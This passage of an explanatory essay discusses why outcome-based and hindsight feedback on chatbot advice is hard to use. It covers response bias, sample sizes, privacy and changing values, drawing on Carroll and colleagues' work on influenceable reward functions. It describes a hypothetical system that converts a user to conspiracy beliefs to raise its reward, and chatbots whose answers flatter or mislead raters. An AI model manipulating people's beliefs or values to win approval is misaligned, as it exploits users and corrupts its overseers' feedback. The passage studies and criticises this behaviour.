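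Most people won't come back to rate old advice, and those who do may be unusual. Low, uneven response rates can even reverse a comparison between two answers. Suppose a blunt answer works for 80% of 1,000 people and a flattering one works for 60% of another 1,000. In both groups, 10% of the people who were helped reply to a follow-up. Among those who weren't helped, 30% reply after the blunt answer but only 5% after the flattering one, perhaps because they blame themselves. The flattering answer would then appear to work better, with 75% of replies reporting success compared with 57% for the blunt answer.

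| Answer | Replies reporting success | Replies reporting failure | Apparent success rate | True success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blunt | 80 | 60 | 57% | 80% |
| Flattering | 60 | 20 | 75% | 60% |

The developer would pick the worse answer, and collecting more replies of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in that choice. Paying people to stay in a study raises response rates, but Mitchell and colleagues note that people still drop out of long studies. They also note that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are reading their conversations.

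Outcomes also have many causes. The student's mark depends on how she slept and which questions came up, as well as on whether she got a hint or a solution. Luck of this sort adds random error, which averages out only over many students. If giving hints rather than solutions raises the chance of passing from 50% to 55%, a developer would need about 1,560 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one student in ten replies, the developer would have to start with about 15,600 in each group. It would also have to assign hints at random, because students who ask for them may already be better students.

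A student's exam result would still not give the developer a preference label in the usual sense, because a comparison needs two answers to the same prompt. The student can't sit the same exam once after a hint and once after a solution. Her result is a score for the answer she got, and nobody will know what the other one would have led to. A simulation can play out both, which is an advantage over waiting for the real result.

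Connecting advice with an outcome requires knowing what the person did in between. BITE keeps browsing history on the person's own computer and asks for it only after a related email arrives. The request covers only the relevant sites and the time between the conversation and the email. Most participants were comfortable with this, though three wanted finer control, such as choosing individual pages. People are least likely to want follow-up on the conversations where later outcomes matter most, such as those about health or a failing marriage. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting people revise their consent during a study. They also point out that the companies that run chatbots own most of the existing long-term records, which outside researchers usually can't see.

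Finally, the developer may have replaced the model by the time an answer's consequences are known. A career change can take a year to judge, and preference data works best when it comes from the current family of models. A reward model could still learn from old outcomes which kinds of answers people tend to regret, but it would have to predict regret for a new model's answers, which may go wrong in ways the old ones didn't.

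### When the answer has changed the rater

Even if a developer solved all of these problems and could ask everyone a year later what they thought of a chatbot's advice, what people want might have changed by then, possibly because of the chatbot.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a man called Bob who doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. By his original values, the first post is worth −100. Once he believes, each further post is worth 100 to him. Three posts therefore total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as he has them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

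Asking Bob at the end makes the problem worse, because by then he approves of every post, including the first. His original objection no longer counts, and a single post is enough to make converting him worthwhile for the system. Carroll and colleagues write that judging a system by the final rating gives it "carte blanche" to influence people. Sharma and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in the thumbs-up ratings of Claude users who had adopted a false belief.

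Liang and colleagues' formulas let a conversation change what people believe about the world, but treat what people value as fixed. That assumption was safe in a five-minute shopping task, where preferences such as wanting 8K resolution didn't change. It is less safe for someone who talks to a chatbot about their life every day for a year, because those conversations could change what they value.

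Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count when a person can change. They find a weakness in each.

| Judgement that counts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- |
| The person's view at each moment, added up over time | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's view at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person's view at the start | Can hold people to values they would have outgrown |
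| The views the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| The person's view at each moment, with any influence on their views forbidden | Often leaves the AI able to do nothing |
| The person's view now, with the future ignored | Misses delayed harm, and makes the AI less capable |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
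| Every view the person could come to hold | Often leaves the AI able to do nothing |

Hindsight ratings follow the second rule in the table, the person's view at the end. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF for chatbots comes close to following it too, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. If so, the problem already exists in ordinary ratings, and waiting gives the chatbot a year rather than a minute to influence the person.

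Shorter delays can miss harm that people notice only later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which people click on but find disappointing, making them less willing to trust the next recommendation. A system optimized only for clicks will keep recommending it, while one optimized over a longer period will account for the lost trust. They report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer delay also gives a system more opportunity to change what a person counts as harm, so no single delay is right for both problems.

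Going by the person's original view has odd results for some people, though it seems like the natural way to protect Bob. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that followed his original wish would push him into writing poetry and keep him at it, however miserable he became.

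The last rule in the table, ParetoUD, is the researchers' own proposal. The AI may influence someone only if the result is at least as good as having no AI, judged by every set of values that person could come to hold. Among the options that pass, the developer picks one for which no alternative is better by one set of values without being worse by another. A chatbot that found someone a healthy meal they also enjoyed might pass, since the meal would please both their cautious and their indulgent selves. For Bob, only leaving him alone passes, because any conspiracy post is a loss by his original values.

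Bob's case seems easy because his new belief is false and his old values were sound, but the payoffs don't record either fact. If the posts were about running, which Bob hated until someone got him started and loved from then on, the payoffs would be identical, and most people would call the influence a favour. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story can make the same influence look welcome. A developer who wants to allow the running and forbid the conspiracies has to judge which changes are good for people, and this raises the same disputes about what a person's interest is.

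The researchers used tiny examples and chose the numbers themselves. These examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. The researchers also assume that the developer knows exactly what a person values at every stage, which makes the problem look easier than it is. They also need a baseline in which the AI does nothing, which is hard to define for a chatbot that someone already uses every day.

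The shopping experiment suggests a partial solution that doesn't quite match any of the eight rules. It used facts learned later to assess whether the outcome met a requirement the customer had before the conversation. A developer could do the same with real users by asking them at the outset what they hope to get from the advice and checking later whether they got it. Bob could say in advance that he wants accurate news, but someone else would have to check the posts, since he now thinks they are accurate. A fixed goal can also go out of date, as the poet's did, and Mitchell and colleagues stress that people's goals shift over months for reasons unrelated to a chatbot.

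People also have wishes about how they change. Someone may want help learning to enjoy exercise, or may not want a chatbot to influence their political views. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent such wishes directly, and they suggest adding a way to do so. Ordinary preference data doesn't record them either, because nobody asks raters or users how they would like to change.
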